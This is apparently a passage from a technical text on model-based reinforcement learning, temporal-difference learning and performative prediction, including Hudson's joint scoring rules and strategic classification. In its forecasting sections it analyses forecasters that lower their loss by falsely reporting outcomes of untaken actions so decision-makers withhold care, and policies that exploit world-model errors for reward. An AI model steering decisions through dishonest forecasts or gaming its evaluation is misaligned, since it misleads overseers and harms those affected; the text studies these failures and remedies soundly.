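If δ is 0.01, planning up to 11 steps ahead rules out reversals larger than 1, the most reward available in one step. For a horizon of 100 steps, δ would have to be about 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. A learned model will rarely meet this condition, because δ is a worst case. The box model fits all its recordings but is completely wrong for pushes above 8, so its δ is 1 and its safe horizon is 2 steps.

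The gradient also doesn't reflect consequences that the model leaves out. If hard pushes scratch the floor but the recordings contain only the positions of boxes, training neither discourages nor encourages scratches. The policy will still scratch the floor whenever that is a side effect of moving the box. Similarly, the replayed traffic in the driving simulator gave the controller no gradient for influencing other drivers.

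### Video world models and the available remedies

Recent work trains robot policies inside models that generate video. The October 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* explains that errors compound along the trajectories the policy chooses. These models are also slow, since many produce each frame by removing noise in repeated passes. A pathwise gradient would have to run back through all those passes, which is one reason to use sampled gradients instead.

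The quality of the world model affects which behaviour earns a reward. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to attempt 16 Minecraft tasks inside several world models. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill in large structures the player had not built. A policy trained in Oasis could be rewarded for building a wall after placing only the first few blocks.

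In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the damage from such errors. Their world model generates eight video frames for each short sequence of robot actions. People who checked 50 generated clips judged 18 to be hallucinated. A second network, trained by comparing generated clips with real recordings of the same actions, predicts how unreliable each clip is. During policy training, they multiply the predicted reward by 1 − αH, where H is the unreliability score and α sets the strength of the penalty. The policy learns from sampled rollouts, so no gradient passes through the video model.

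The table gives success rates on three groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, in which a robot arm handles objects. WMPO and WoVR are earlier methods that also train policies in a video world model.

| Method | Average | Spatial | Goal | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training in the world model | 48.7% | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% |
| WMPO | 56.8% | 67.8% | 54.6% | 48.0% |
| WoVR, without its updates to the world model | 60.9% | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% |
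| HaWMPO | 63.7% | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% |

Most of the improvement over the starting policy came from training in a world model at all, even an imperfect one. HaWMPO's advantage over WoVR is small, and Chen and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each group of tasks. On a real G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the starting policy, but 40 trials are too few to establish differences this small. None of these figures directly measures exploitation, which would require comparing the same policy's predicted and real success rates.

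Older remedies also try to keep the policy where the model is reliable. One approach trains several world models on the same recordings and treats predictions as unreliable where the models differ. MOReL, a 2020 method described in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, ends a simulated rollout in an absorbing state, which the policy cannot leave, whenever the next step is too uncertain. Another approach uses short rollouts that start from recorded states, so errors have less time to build up. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human behaviour has a similar purpose.

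Ensembles fail when all the models make the same mistake. Several straight-line models of the box would agree that a force of 10 moves it 5 metres. Short rollouts wouldn't help either, because the error occurs in the first step. Pushing the real box once with a force of 10 would reveal the error.

Collecting fresh data is therefore the most direct remedy, and the first three versions of Dreamer do this throughout training. According to the October survey, World-VLA-Loop feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into its video model, because a fixed model fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. On a physical robot, this means running a partly trained policy and accepting some failures. Fresh data can correct the model's errors only in what the recordings measure. More pushes would reveal the carpet, but the world model would learn about the scratches only if someone also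 recorded the state of the floor.

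## Predictions scored against the model's own later predictions

The critics that help train policies can themselves be trained by waiting until a rollout ends, adding up the rewards and using the total as a fixed label. These labels are noisy because everything that happens during the rollout affects the total, and a task with no natural end never produces one. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead trains each prediction towards a later prediction by the same model.

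Suppose a navigation app predicts a 30-minute journey when a driver sets off. Ten minutes later the traffic is heavy, and the app predicts 35 more minutes. TD learning updates the first prediction before the driver arrives. It uses 10 + 35 = 45 minutes as the target and moves the prediction from 30 towards 45.

In general, let V(s) be the critic's prediction of the future reward from state s, with discount factor γ. When an agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, the TD error is

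δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the values are correct, this error averages zero in every state, a condition known as the Bellman equation. But the target, r + γV(s′), depends on the same weights as the prediction, so training can shrink the error by correcting the prediction or by moving the target toward the prediction.

### Two updates

With weights w and step size α, the two main update rules are:

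Semi-gradient: w ← w + αδ ∇V(s)

Residual gradient: w ← w + αδ [∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)]

The semi-gradient puts a stop-gradient around the target and keeps only the direct term. Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995) proposed the residual gradient, which is the full derivative of the squared TD error. Its extra part, −γ∇V(s′), has the same place in the algebra as the influence term.

In the navigation example, γ is 1 and the error is 15 minutes. Suppose the app can adjust its two predictions separately, with a step size of 0.1. Both rules raise the first prediction from 30 to 31.5 minutes. The residual gradient also lowers the second from 35 to 33.5 minutes, moving it towards the first, even though the app had better information when it made the second because it had seen the traffic.

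The semi-gradient is far more common in practice, but it is harder to analyse because TD learning does not follow the gradient of any known objective, as *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) points out. No known quantity is therefore guaranteed to fall with each step.

### The A-split example

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, use a three-state example to show what goes wrong when training minimizes the squared TD error. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. There is no discounting, so the correct values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

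Semi-gradient learning finds these values. It trains B towards 1, C towards 0, and A towards whichever of them came next, which averages 1/2.

Minimizing the squared error gives a different answer. Writing A, B and C for the three values, the expected loss over an episode is

½[(B − A)² + (1 − B)²] + ½[(C − A)² + C²]

The value of B now appears in two errors, one for the step into B and one for the step out of it. The loss is lowest when B is halfway between A and 1, C is halfway between A and 0, and A is the average of B and C. The only solution is A = 1/2, B = 3/4 and C = 1/4.

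| Training method | A | B | C | Squared error leaving A | Squared error leaving B or C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-gradient | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Minimizing the squared TD error | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The wrong values have half the loss of the correct ones. Even with the correct values, the prediction rises or falls by 1/2 after A, and the loss penalizes that change. The model can't make the transition from A less random, but it can shrink the change by giving B and C more similar values.

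The average squared TD error in a state is the square of the average error plus the variance of the error. The average error is the Bellman error, which is zero for correct values. The variance measures how unpredictable the next target is. The rating agency's expected loss split the same way, into inaccuracy and unpredictability.

Frequent predictions make the variance a much bigger problem. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting*, Kobeissi and Bach (2022) consider a state that changes continuously, with both drift and random movement, while a program observes it at short intervals. Over an interval of length Δt, the reward is proportional to Δt, but the random movement is proportional to √Δt. When Δt is 0.01, √Δt is 0.1, which is ten times larger. As the interval shrinks, the variance dominates the loss, and gradient descent on the squared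 error can converge only to the same value for every state. They prove that semi-gradient TD learning still converges when the model is linear in its weights and the intervals shrink on a suitable schedule.

### Sampling the next state twice

A natural repair is to minimize the squared Bellman error, which leaves out the variance. Its gradient for one state is

2 · E[δ] · E[∇δ]

This is a product of two averages over possible next states. A program that computes δ·∇δ from one observed next state estimates the average of the product instead, because both factors use the same random draw. To avoid this error, known as the double-sampling problem, the program needs two independent next states from the same starting state, one for δ and one for its gradient.

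Suppose the values in the A-split example are already correct. With a single draw, a move to B gives an error of +1/2, so the residual gradient lowers B's value. A move to C gives an error of −1/2, so it raises C's value. Every episode that starts at A therefore moves the values of B and C closer together. With two draws, one next state sets the error and the other determines which value changes. When the second draw is B, the first is equally likely to have given an error of +1/2 or −1/2, so the changes to B's value cancel on average and the correct values are preserved.

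An agent in the real world gets only one next state from A, since it can't go back and try again. A simulator can return to A and draw a second next state. Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson (2020) observe in *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* that a learned world model can also supply the second draw. If the environment and the policy are deterministic, the two draws would be identical, so one is enough.

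Two draws don't help when the model represents different states identically. In the A-presplit variant, half the episodes start in A1, which always leads to B, and half in A2, which always leads to C. The model represents A1 and A2 as the same state, so it has to give them the same value. Nothing is random after the start, so a second draw from A1 is always B. Minimizing the Bellman error now gives B and C values of 3/4 and 1/4 even with two draws, while the semi-gradient still gives 1 and 0.

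The data from both examples look exactly alike to a learner that can't distinguish A1 from A2, but the values that minimize the Bellman error differ between the examples. The learner therefore can't determine those values from such data, however much it has. Zhang and colleagues list this among the main objections to the Bellman error as a training objective.

### How the semi-gradient can diverge

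The stop-gradient introduces its own risk, as an example with two states and one weight shows. Suppose the estimated value of the first state is w and that of the second is 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and γ is 0.99. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero.

If w starts at 10, the second state has an estimated value of 20, so the TD error is 0.99 × 20 − 10 = 9.8. With a step size of 0.1, the semi-gradient raises w to 10.98. That brings the first value closer to the old target, but it also raises the second value to 21.96, so the error grows. Each update on this transition multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates w is about 115,000. The residual gradient includes the effect on the second value and lowers w by about 10% per update.

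Retraining fully in each round also fails. If a program froze the target, fitted w to it completely and repeated the process, each round would multiply w by 1.98. This is because the slope of the target with respect to the prediction is greater than one, as it is at the newspaper's unstable 60% forecast.

The example depends on training only on the move from the first state to the second. Suppose the episode ends after the second state, with no reward. An update on that final step would cut w by 40%, more than enough to cancel the growth. Data collected by following the evaluated policy would include this step as often as the first, but data from a different policy, called off-policy data, may not.

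Baird's counterexample, from the 1995 paper, is a problem in which this happens. The usual version has seven states and eight weights. Six states have the value 2wᵢ + w₈, each with its own wᵢ, and the seventh has the value w₇ + 2w₈. All rewards are zero, so setting every weight to zero gives exactly the right values. The evaluated policy always moves to the seventh state, but the data contain all seven states equally often. Raising the first six values towards the seventh raises w₈, which counts twice in the seventh value. The weights grow without limit for any positive step size, even if the program replaces samples with exact averages. Training would converge if the program updated states as often as the evaluated policy visits them.

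### Keeping part of the missing term

The residual gradient converges under mild conditions, including with neural networks and off-policy data, but usually slowly. Networks tend to represent neighbouring states similarly, so ∇V(s) and ∇V(s′) nearly cancel. If a weight raises both values equally and γ is 0.99, the residual gradient for that weight is a hundredth of the semi-gradient. Baird therefore proposed residual algorithms, which multiply the γ∇V(s′) term by a number η between 0 (the semi-gradient) and 1 (the residual gradient).

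Gradient-TD methods, which researchers developed from 2009 onwards, change the objective instead. They minimize the projected Bellman error, the part of the Bellman error that the model's own features can represent. For a linear model, one such update is

w ← w + α[δ∇V(s) − γh(s)∇V(s′)]

where h(s) is a second learned prediction, of the average TD error in state s. The residual gradient has δ in place of h(s). Using the average removes the need for a second draw. In the A-split example the average error at A is zero for correct values, so the extra part vanishes and B and C stay where they are. The same is true of A-presplit, because h can't tell A1 from A2 either.

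Gradient-TD methods remain stable on off-policy data at roughly twice the computation per step, but they can be slow. In a standard simulation of Baird's counterexample, the projected error quickly approaches zero, but after 1,000 updates the values are typically still wrong by almost 2. Zhang and colleagues add that large variance has limited the methods' success to simple problems.

Zhang and colleagues revive Baird's mixture for deep networks. They start from DDPG, which already computes its targets with a target network, a slowly updated copy of its critic that keeps the target from moving with every step. Adding the residual part directly to DDPG did not help. They got better results by also using the target network for the earlier prediction whenever the update pulls the later prediction towards it.

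They tested the method on 33 simulated control tasks, nearly all of them deterministic, so one next state was enough. They measured learning speed by the area under the reward curve during training, which rose by 20% for the median task and 41% on average. They chose a weight η of 0.05 on one task and used it on all of them. On the task used to choose it, every variant failed when η was 0.8 or 1. A similar change to an agent for Atari games made little difference in the three games they tried. These results suggest that giving the residual gradient a small weight can help, but they don't support using it alone.

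The residual part may be more useful with a learned world model. The critic has little experience of states that the model imagines, so its value estimates for them make poor targets. The residual update trains the critic on the imagined next state as well as the real starting state. With a perfect model, this improved on plain DDPG in four of five tasks, while two other ways of using the model each did so in two. With a learned model, it was clearly the best method on two tasks but failed badly on a third, the running robot HalfCheetah, until the researchers lowered η from 0.2 to 0.05.

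### Low error, wrong values

A deeper objection to the residual gradient is that it may succeed at minimizing the wrong thing. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, compare the Bellman error with the value error, the distance between a predicted value and the true one. If Δ(s) is the value error, the Bellman error is

Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′)]

A critic's errors at successive states partly cancel in the Bellman error when they are in the same direction. With γ at 0.99, a critic that overestimates every state by 100 has a Bellman error of 1. A critic whose values are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low has the same Bellman error on average. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that an average Bellman error of 1, measured over the states the policy visits, is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The objective therefore limits the value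 error, but too loosely to determine which of two critics is better.

Missing data can remove even that limit. Suppose a dataset contains a move from one state to another, with no reward, but nothing about what follows. The true value of both states is zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic can assign 99 to the first and 100 to the second and still have zero Bellman error on the dataset. The second state's value never has to match a recorded reward, so training can set it to whatever reduces the first state's error. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that methods which minimize the error directly "may influence target values" in this way. The semi-gradient can also end up with such values, but its updates aren't computed to reduce the first state's error by changing the second state's value.

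The experiments used three methods to train critics on standard simulated robot tasks, with a million transitions collected by the policy being evaluated. Directly minimizing the Bellman error produced the lowest Bellman error, followed by an iterative method that holds its targets fixed, then training on complete returns. But direct minimization had a higher average value error than the iterative method. With off-policy data the gap widened, and direct minimization reached a Bellman error near zero while its values were far off, even for states in the dataset.

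Researchers still use both full-gradient and semi-gradient methods. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) sorts recent methods for learning from recorded data by which gradient they use, and both kinds appear throughout its list. The paper's new method for imitating experts uses the full gradient, and its new method for learning from recorded rewards uses the semi-gradient. Many of the full-gradient methods on the list have objectives other than the squared Bellman error, so the criticism above doesn't automatically apply to them.

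*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, October 2026) proves that semi-gradient training can converge for two-layer neural networks, in the limit of very great width, if random noise is added to the updates and large weights are penalised. If the target stayed frozen, the network would approach the best fit at a guaranteed rate, ρτ, where τ is the noise level. Another constant, Lₚ, limits how strongly changes in the target affect the fit. If ρτ is greater than Lₚ, training converges exponentially fast to a single fixed point, and refitting to a frozen target multiplies the distance to that point by at most Lₚ/(ρτ). Retraining a forecaster converges in much the same way when the world responds weakly enough to its forecasts.

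In the two-state example, a penalty that subtracts αw at each update would turn growth of 9.8% into a decline of 0.2%, but it also introduces bias because it pulls every value towards zero. Zero is correct in that example but wrong wherever the agent earns rewards. Settai and colleagues bound the error that their additions cause, and they extend the convergence result to a form of Q-learning, which learns the values of actions from off-policy data. Their theorem doesn't cover most current agents, which use deeper networks trained without such noise.

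### From values to events

State B gives a reward of 1 in every episode, whatever value the model predicts for it. When the residual gradient lowers that value to 3/4, the prediction changes but the reward doesn't. The same holds for any fixed set of recorded transitions. The extra term is algebraically similar to the influence term, but it comes from differentiating through the model's own later prediction instead of through a response function. The loss falls because the model has shifted that later prediction, which serves as its target.

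When an agent uses its value estimates to choose actions, errors in those estimates change what happens. Suppose an agent can enter B or take a certain reward of 0.8. If it correctly values B at 1, it enters B and receives 1, but if it values B at 3/4, it takes the 0.8. When a policy is trained through a critic, as in DDPG, distortions in the critic also change how the policy acts, and so what data it collects next.

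Neither critic update has a term for this. Both treat what happened as fixed, as the newspaper's live training does. It is the policy's update that trains the agent to influence events, and it does so to increase reward. If a program also differentiated the critic's squared error through the choice of action, the agent could lower that error by going wherever the next value is easy to predict, whatever the reward there.

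Other people can also act on the values. Suppose the rating agency updates its forecast of a missed delivery every week and trains each forecast towards the next one. It publishes 20% one week, and after a fire at the supplier's factory its model's next forecast is 50%. A residual update with a step size of 0.1 would lower the model's forecast for a supplier in that situation to 47%. If the agency publishes 47% the next time this happens, and customers' reactions add 0.3 points of risk for each point of forecast, as in the first delivery example, the true risk will be 0.9 points lower than if it published 50%. The update lowered the forecast only to bring it closer to the previous week's, and it contains no term for the reduction in risk.

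## Forecasters trained through the decision their forecast informs

Many forecasts affect outcomes because people use them to make decisions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of one type die 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate, because any forecast above 70% brings extra care, which lowers their chance of dying to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%.

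Under squared error, the expected loss is (p − 0.9)² + 0.09 without care and (p − 0.2)² + 0.16 with it. The loss is lowest, at 0.13, when the forecast is exactly 70%, the highest value that doesn't trigger care. Just above 70%, it jumps to 0.41. The forecast with the best score therefore leaves patients without care, which raises their risk of death from 20% to 90%.

Live training on recorded outcomes keeps moving the forecast back and forth across the 70% threshold. Training raises the forecast when it is below the threshold, because more patients die than it predicted, and lowers it when it is above, because fewer die. Near the threshold, the downward steps are 2.5 times as large as the upward ones, so the forecast spends about five-sevenths of its time below. As a result, about 29% of patients get extra care and 70% die. The average forecast matches the death rate, although each patient's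 forecast is badly wrong.

Hudson cites Bell and colleagues' 2021 work on reinforcement learning in environments that respond to the agent's policy for this failure to settle. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), that work showed that agents that learn the values of actions cannot converge to a policy that stops being the best choice once they adopt it.

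Differentiating through the hospital's rule doesn't help, because a hard threshold gives a pathwise gradient of zero, as in the earlier throwing example. The influence term appears if doctors apply the rule loosely. Suppose the chance of care is

1 / (1 + e^(−40(p − 0.7)))

which rises smoothly from 2% at a forecast of 60% to 98% at a forecast of 80%.

| Hospital's rule | Training or scoring | Forecast | Patients given care | Mortality |
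|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | Live training | Hovers around 70% | 29% | 70% |
| Hard threshold | Lowest squared error | 70% | 0% | 90% |
| Smooth curve | Direct term only | 68% | 31% | 68% |
| Smooth curve | Direct and influence terms | 63% | 6% | 86% |

With the smooth curve, an accurate forecast exists, and training can reach it by taking small steps along the direct term. Adding the influence term lowers the forecast by only five percentage points, but most of the patients who would have received care then don't receive it.

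### Forecasting each action separately

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for mortality with extra care and one for mortality without it. The correct answers, 20% and 90%, don't depend on what the forecaster publishes, provided the forecast affects mortality only through the choice of care. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that, if we assume only which variables can affect which, correct forecasts are certain to exist exactly when the action blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. A gloomy forecast that also frightens patients would violate this condition. Hudson adds that the actions must be specific, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecaster can still influence which dish the diner orders.

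The hospital can check only the forecast for the treatment it chooses, so a forecaster can lower its expected loss by lying about the other treatment. Suppose the hospital picks the treatment with the lower predicted mortality. Honest forecasts lead it to give extra care, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that 95% of patients will die even with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The forecast of 90% mortality without extra care is then accurate, the expected loss falls to 0.09, and nobody discovers that the other forecast was false.

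Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. When a decision-maker always takes the action with the most attractive forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can guarantee both the best action and an honest forecast for it. In their example, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.69. By claiming that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the forecaster gets the other one chosen and reduces the expected loss to 0.56.

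With two outcomes and a scoring rule that is strictly proper and symmetric, such as squared error, an honest forecast has its worst expected score at even odds. If the best action has even odds of a good outcome and another action is more predictable, the forecaster always gains by making the best action look bad. Symmetry matters because a rule that favoured good outcomes would require the decision-maker to specify which outcomes are good.

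There are ways around the problem with a single forecaster, but each has a drawback. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. If the hospital withheld care from 1% of patients at random, it would multiply the loss in those cases by 100. Each forecast would then count equally no matter how often the hospital chose each treatment, so the forecaster would gain nothing by lying. But the hospital would have to withhold care from some patients it expected to save.

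Another approach, from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in 2020, rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. A forecaster rewarded for each survivor would recommend extra care, but could predict 30% mortality instead of 20% without losing any reward. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* fixes this by adding a reward for accuracy that is too small to outweigh the difference in value between two actions. The decision-maker still has to assign a numerical value to each outcome.

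The same paper proposes subtracting an estimate of the outcome's unpredictability from the loss, which leaves only the forecast's inaccuracy. This requires at least two observations of each action taken. In the hospital example, honest forecasts and the lie about care would then both have an expected loss of zero, so the forecaster would no longer benefit from the lie but would have no reason to avoid it.

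### A network trained through the choice

Hudson tested what happens when training includes the influence term in such a decision. The simulated world has eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the context. A neural network with fixed random weights sets the true probability of each outcome for each context and action. A second network learns to forecast those probabilities for all eight actions.

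A simulated decision-maker, the principal, has a randomly generated utility function and uses the forecasts to calculate each action's expected utility. A softmax converts the expected utilities into probabilities of choosing each action, so the principal is more likely to choose actions with higher expected utility. The smooth curve in the hospital example is a softmax with two options. The forecaster's loss is cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss applied to eight outcomes, and the program differentiates through the principal's choice.

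Let D(a) be the probability that the principal chooses action a, and ℓ(a) the expected loss of the forecast for that action. The total expected loss and its gradient are

L = Σ D(a) ℓ(a)

∇L = Σ D(a) ∇ℓ(a) + Σ ℓ(a) ∇D(a)

The first sum is the direct term, which improves the forecasts for actions the principal is likely to choose. The second is the influence term, which changes the choice. For a standard softmax, its slope with respect to the predicted utility of action a is D(a)(ℓ(a) − L). If the forecast for an action has a higher loss than average, gradient descent through this term lowers the action's predicted utility, which makes the principal less likely to choose it.

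The forecaster became more accurate about the actions the principal chose, and ended with the best score on that measure of any model in the experiment. Its accuracy across all eight actions, weighted equally, rose at first and then fell sharply, a decline that someone checking only the outcomes of the chosen actions would have missed. The principal's utility stopped rising at about the same time, but it kept rising for forecasters trained with Hudson's remedy. The differences were statistically significant.

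Hudson explains that the steering reinforces itself. A poor forecast for an action has a high loss, which strengthens the incentive to steer the principal away from that action. Training also discourages correcting the forecast if the correction would make the principal more likely to choose the action.

The hospital example shows how this can happen. Suppose the forecast without care stays at the correct 90%, and the forecast with care is m. The hospital provides care with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−40(0.9 − m))), and the loss is squared error. When the slope of the loss with respect to m is positive, gradient descent lowers m towards the true 20%.

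| Predicted mortality with care | Chance of care | Direct term | Influence term | Total slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nearly 100% | 0 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| 80% | 98% | +1.18 | −0.30 | +0.87 |
| 85% | 88% | +1.15 | −2.07 | −0.92 |
| 95% | 12% | +0.18 | −2.66 | −2.48 |

Training corrects a forecast that starts below about 83%, but makes a higher one worse until it reaches 100%, where the hospital gives care to only 2% of patients. The expected loss at 100% is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for honest forecasts. As the forecast worsens, the hospital gives care less often, so the direct term has less effect.

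Starting out accurate protects the forecaster in this example because the hospital then almost never withholds care, so there is almost no gradient to follow. Hudson's results, by contrast, changed little when the forecaster was first trained on historical data.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more forecasters for predictions and score each one by how much its raw score exceeds the others' average. With two forecasters, the competition is zero-sum. An action with more predictable outcomes improves both raw scores equally, so the improvement cancels. Neither forecaster benefits from making outcomes less predictable.

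Suppose forecasters A and B both know that 20% of patients die with care and 90% die without it. For each option, the hospital uses the lower of their two mortality forecasts. Each forecaster's score is the other's squared error minus its own. If both claim that 95% die with care, the hospital withholds it and both score zero. But if B switches to 20%, the hospital provides care and B wins by 0.56. Understating mortality fails too. If A claims that only 10% die without care, the hospital withholds it, and B can win by 0.64 with a forecast of 90%.

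The general proof follows the same steps. In an equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report, every expected score must be zero. With two forecasters, this is because either could guarantee a tie by copying the other's report. If a forecaster exaggerates an action's benefits enough to get it chosen, another can win by reporting the truth about that action. If a forecaster understates the best action, another can report the truth, get the action chosen and win. Neither situation can be an equilibrium, so in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and has honest forecasts for it.

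A decision-maker who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average them instead. Hudson proves that this also works with two forecasters if the decision-maker's preferences meet a mild condition, which holds for anyone who maximizes expected utility. Forecasts for actions not taken don't affect the score, so forecasters have no incentive to lie in those forecasts but little incentive to get them right. The decision-maker can get honest forecasts for several actions by choosing among those actions at random, without ever taking one that would be unacceptable if the truth were known.

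The method can also handle detailed lists of actions. A decision-maker can split the list in half, ask for a forecast for each half, and repeat with the half that has the better forecast. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions.

Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule gives these guarantees for all the preferences a decision-maker might have, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce them by accident.

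The guarantees require the forecasters to share the same beliefs. Hudson's longer account, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that an ignorant rival brings back the incentive to steer. Suppose B always predicts 50%, which gives it a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, and the hospital averages the forecasts. If A is honest, the hospital provides care and A wins by 0.09. If A instead predicts 95% mortality with care, the averages are 72.5% with care and 70% without, so the hospital withholds care and A wins by 0.16.

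Using two copies of the same model avoids most of this difference in knowledge, provided each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed. After a long search, Hudson became sceptical that any scoring rule could guarantee honesty from forecasters with private information. Zero-sum scoring also lets forecasters raise their scores by influencing the outcome in other ways. For example, if everyone else expects a candidate to win an election, a forecaster could bribe the candidate to withdraw and then predict the rival's victory.

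The account also considers ordinary forecasts that aren't conditional on an action. If one forecaster publishes a forecast and the others then submit hidden ones, zero-sum scoring leads to a fixed point whenever one exists, but makes the forecasters indifferent between fixed points. In the earlier newspaper example, they would have no preference between a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run.

### Training the steering away

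Hudson implemented the competition in two ways. In the exact version, the forecaster competes against a copy of itself that makes identical predictions, with a stop-gradient around the copy's output. The other version uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. These compete against each other, again with a stop-gradient around the opponent. Both versions improved accuracy on the chosen actions and across all actions, and they performed very similarly.

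If ℓ′(a) is the opponent's loss, the influence term becomes

Σ [ℓ(a) − ℓ′(a)] ∇D(a)

Identical forecasts have identical losses, so this sum is zero and the exact version leaves only the direct term, much as a stop-gradient around the principal's choice would.

The second experiment began with a forecaster that had already learned to steer. Hudson kept training it with each version of the competition and, for comparison, with the gradient through the principal's choice removed. *Avoiding Incentives for Performative Prediction in AI*, Hudson's project page on the funding site Manifund, describes this removal as a stop-gradient through the choice of action.

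Removing the gradient with a stop-gradient reduced the steering, and the exact competition had almost the same effect. The version with two different forecasts reduced steering faster, levelled off at higher accuracy and gave the principal higher utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over the stop-gradient but not over the exact competition. Because the stop-gradient and the exact competition have nearly identical gradients, the benefit of using different forecasts is less certain than the comparison with the stop-gradient alone suggests.

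The hospital example suggests why a stop-gradient might work slowly. Once the forecaster predicts that every patient who receives care will die, the hospital rarely provides care and so rarely sees that the forecast is wrong. The forecast is 80 percentage points too high, but the direct term is only 0.03. It would be 1.6 if the hospital always provided care.

Hudson has offered two explanations for the faster recovery with different forecasts but has tested neither. The preprint, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), suggests that the principal chose a wider range of actions during training. The 2025 version suggests that the more accurate forecast gains from having its action chosen, which helps training move away from a bad forecast.

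The second explanation works in the hospital example. Suppose the two forecasts of mortality with care are 95% and 99%, and the hospital uses the lower one. The direct term for the 95% forecast is 0.18. Its influence term is now +0.26, because it would be more accurate than the 99% forecast if the hospital provided care. Both terms lower the forecast towards the truth, so here the influence term helps to correct the earlier steering.

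Hudson found no major changes when the principal averaged the forecasts, when it chose only among actions with above-median expected utility, or when the loss was squared error. Using more than two forecasts also made little difference. All these tests used the same kind of small artificial world, in which the program is given the principal's exact decision rule. A real hospital would have to estimate how its doctors respond to forecasts. Hudson considers the theory more important than the experiments, because we may learn little from small models about future systems that deliberately pursue accuracy. Such systems could find ways to steer outcomes without a gradient through the decision.

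How people use a forecaster after training also affects the outcome. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) trains a model on past cases in which someone made a prediction and then observed the outcome. The model learns what tends to follow each possible prediction, and a separate decision rule selects which prediction to publish. Changing this rule from maximizing accuracy to maximizing a chosen outcome changes the results without retraining the model. A hospital with such a model could choose 70%, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, and withhold care. It could also choose any higher forecast, accept a larger error and save most of the patients.

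## Classifiers trained through a model of how people respond

When a bank or university uses a classifier to make decisions about people, those people may change the information it uses. Students from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a university might consider how many books an applicant has at home. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that parents could then buy books nobody reads.

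They model this as a game in which the institution moves first. It publishes a classifier f, which outputs +1 to accept and −1 to reject. A person with features x then picks new features x′, at a cost of c(x, x′), to maximize

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

The solution is the person's best response, Δ(x). Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so people change their features only if doing so gets them accepted and costs less than 2. Their labels, such as whether they would repay a loan, stay the same, and the institution tries to make f(Δ(x)) match them. Methods such as PerfGD estimate people's responses from past deployments, whereas strategic classification derives them from an assumed cost of changing features.

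### Raising the threshold

Suppose applicants' original scores range evenly from 0 to 10, and those with original scores of 5 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant and each extra point costs 2, so nobody will raise their score by more than one point. If the classifier accepts everyone at 5 or above, applicants between 4 and 5 will raise their scores to 5, and 10% of all applicants will be accepted without being qualified.

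With a threshold of 6, unqualified applicants would need more than one extra point, so they don't try. Qualified applicants between 5 and 6 now have to raise their scores to pass. Every decision is correct, because the higher threshold changes who finds it worthwhile to respond. This is a form of steering, although it changes applicants' features and not their labels.

Repeated retraining doesn't raise the threshold this far. When the threshold is 5, applicants who start between 4 and 5 all raise their scores to exactly 5. They are unqualified, so retraining moves the threshold just above 5 to exclude them, but most of them then raise their scores to the new threshold. As the threshold rises, the group that scores exactly at it loses unqualified people at the bottom and gains qualified people at the top. At 5.5 the group contains equal numbers of each, so excluding it would no longer reduce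 errors. Retraining stops there, with 5% of applicants wrongly accepted.

### Making the best response differentiable

Training can anticipate the response if it includes the influence term. For a loss ℓ and weights θ, the full derivative is

dℓ/dθ = ∂ℓ/∂θ + (∂ℓ/∂Δ)(∂Δ/∂θ)

*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) calls the direct term the direct derivative and the influence term the indirect derivative.

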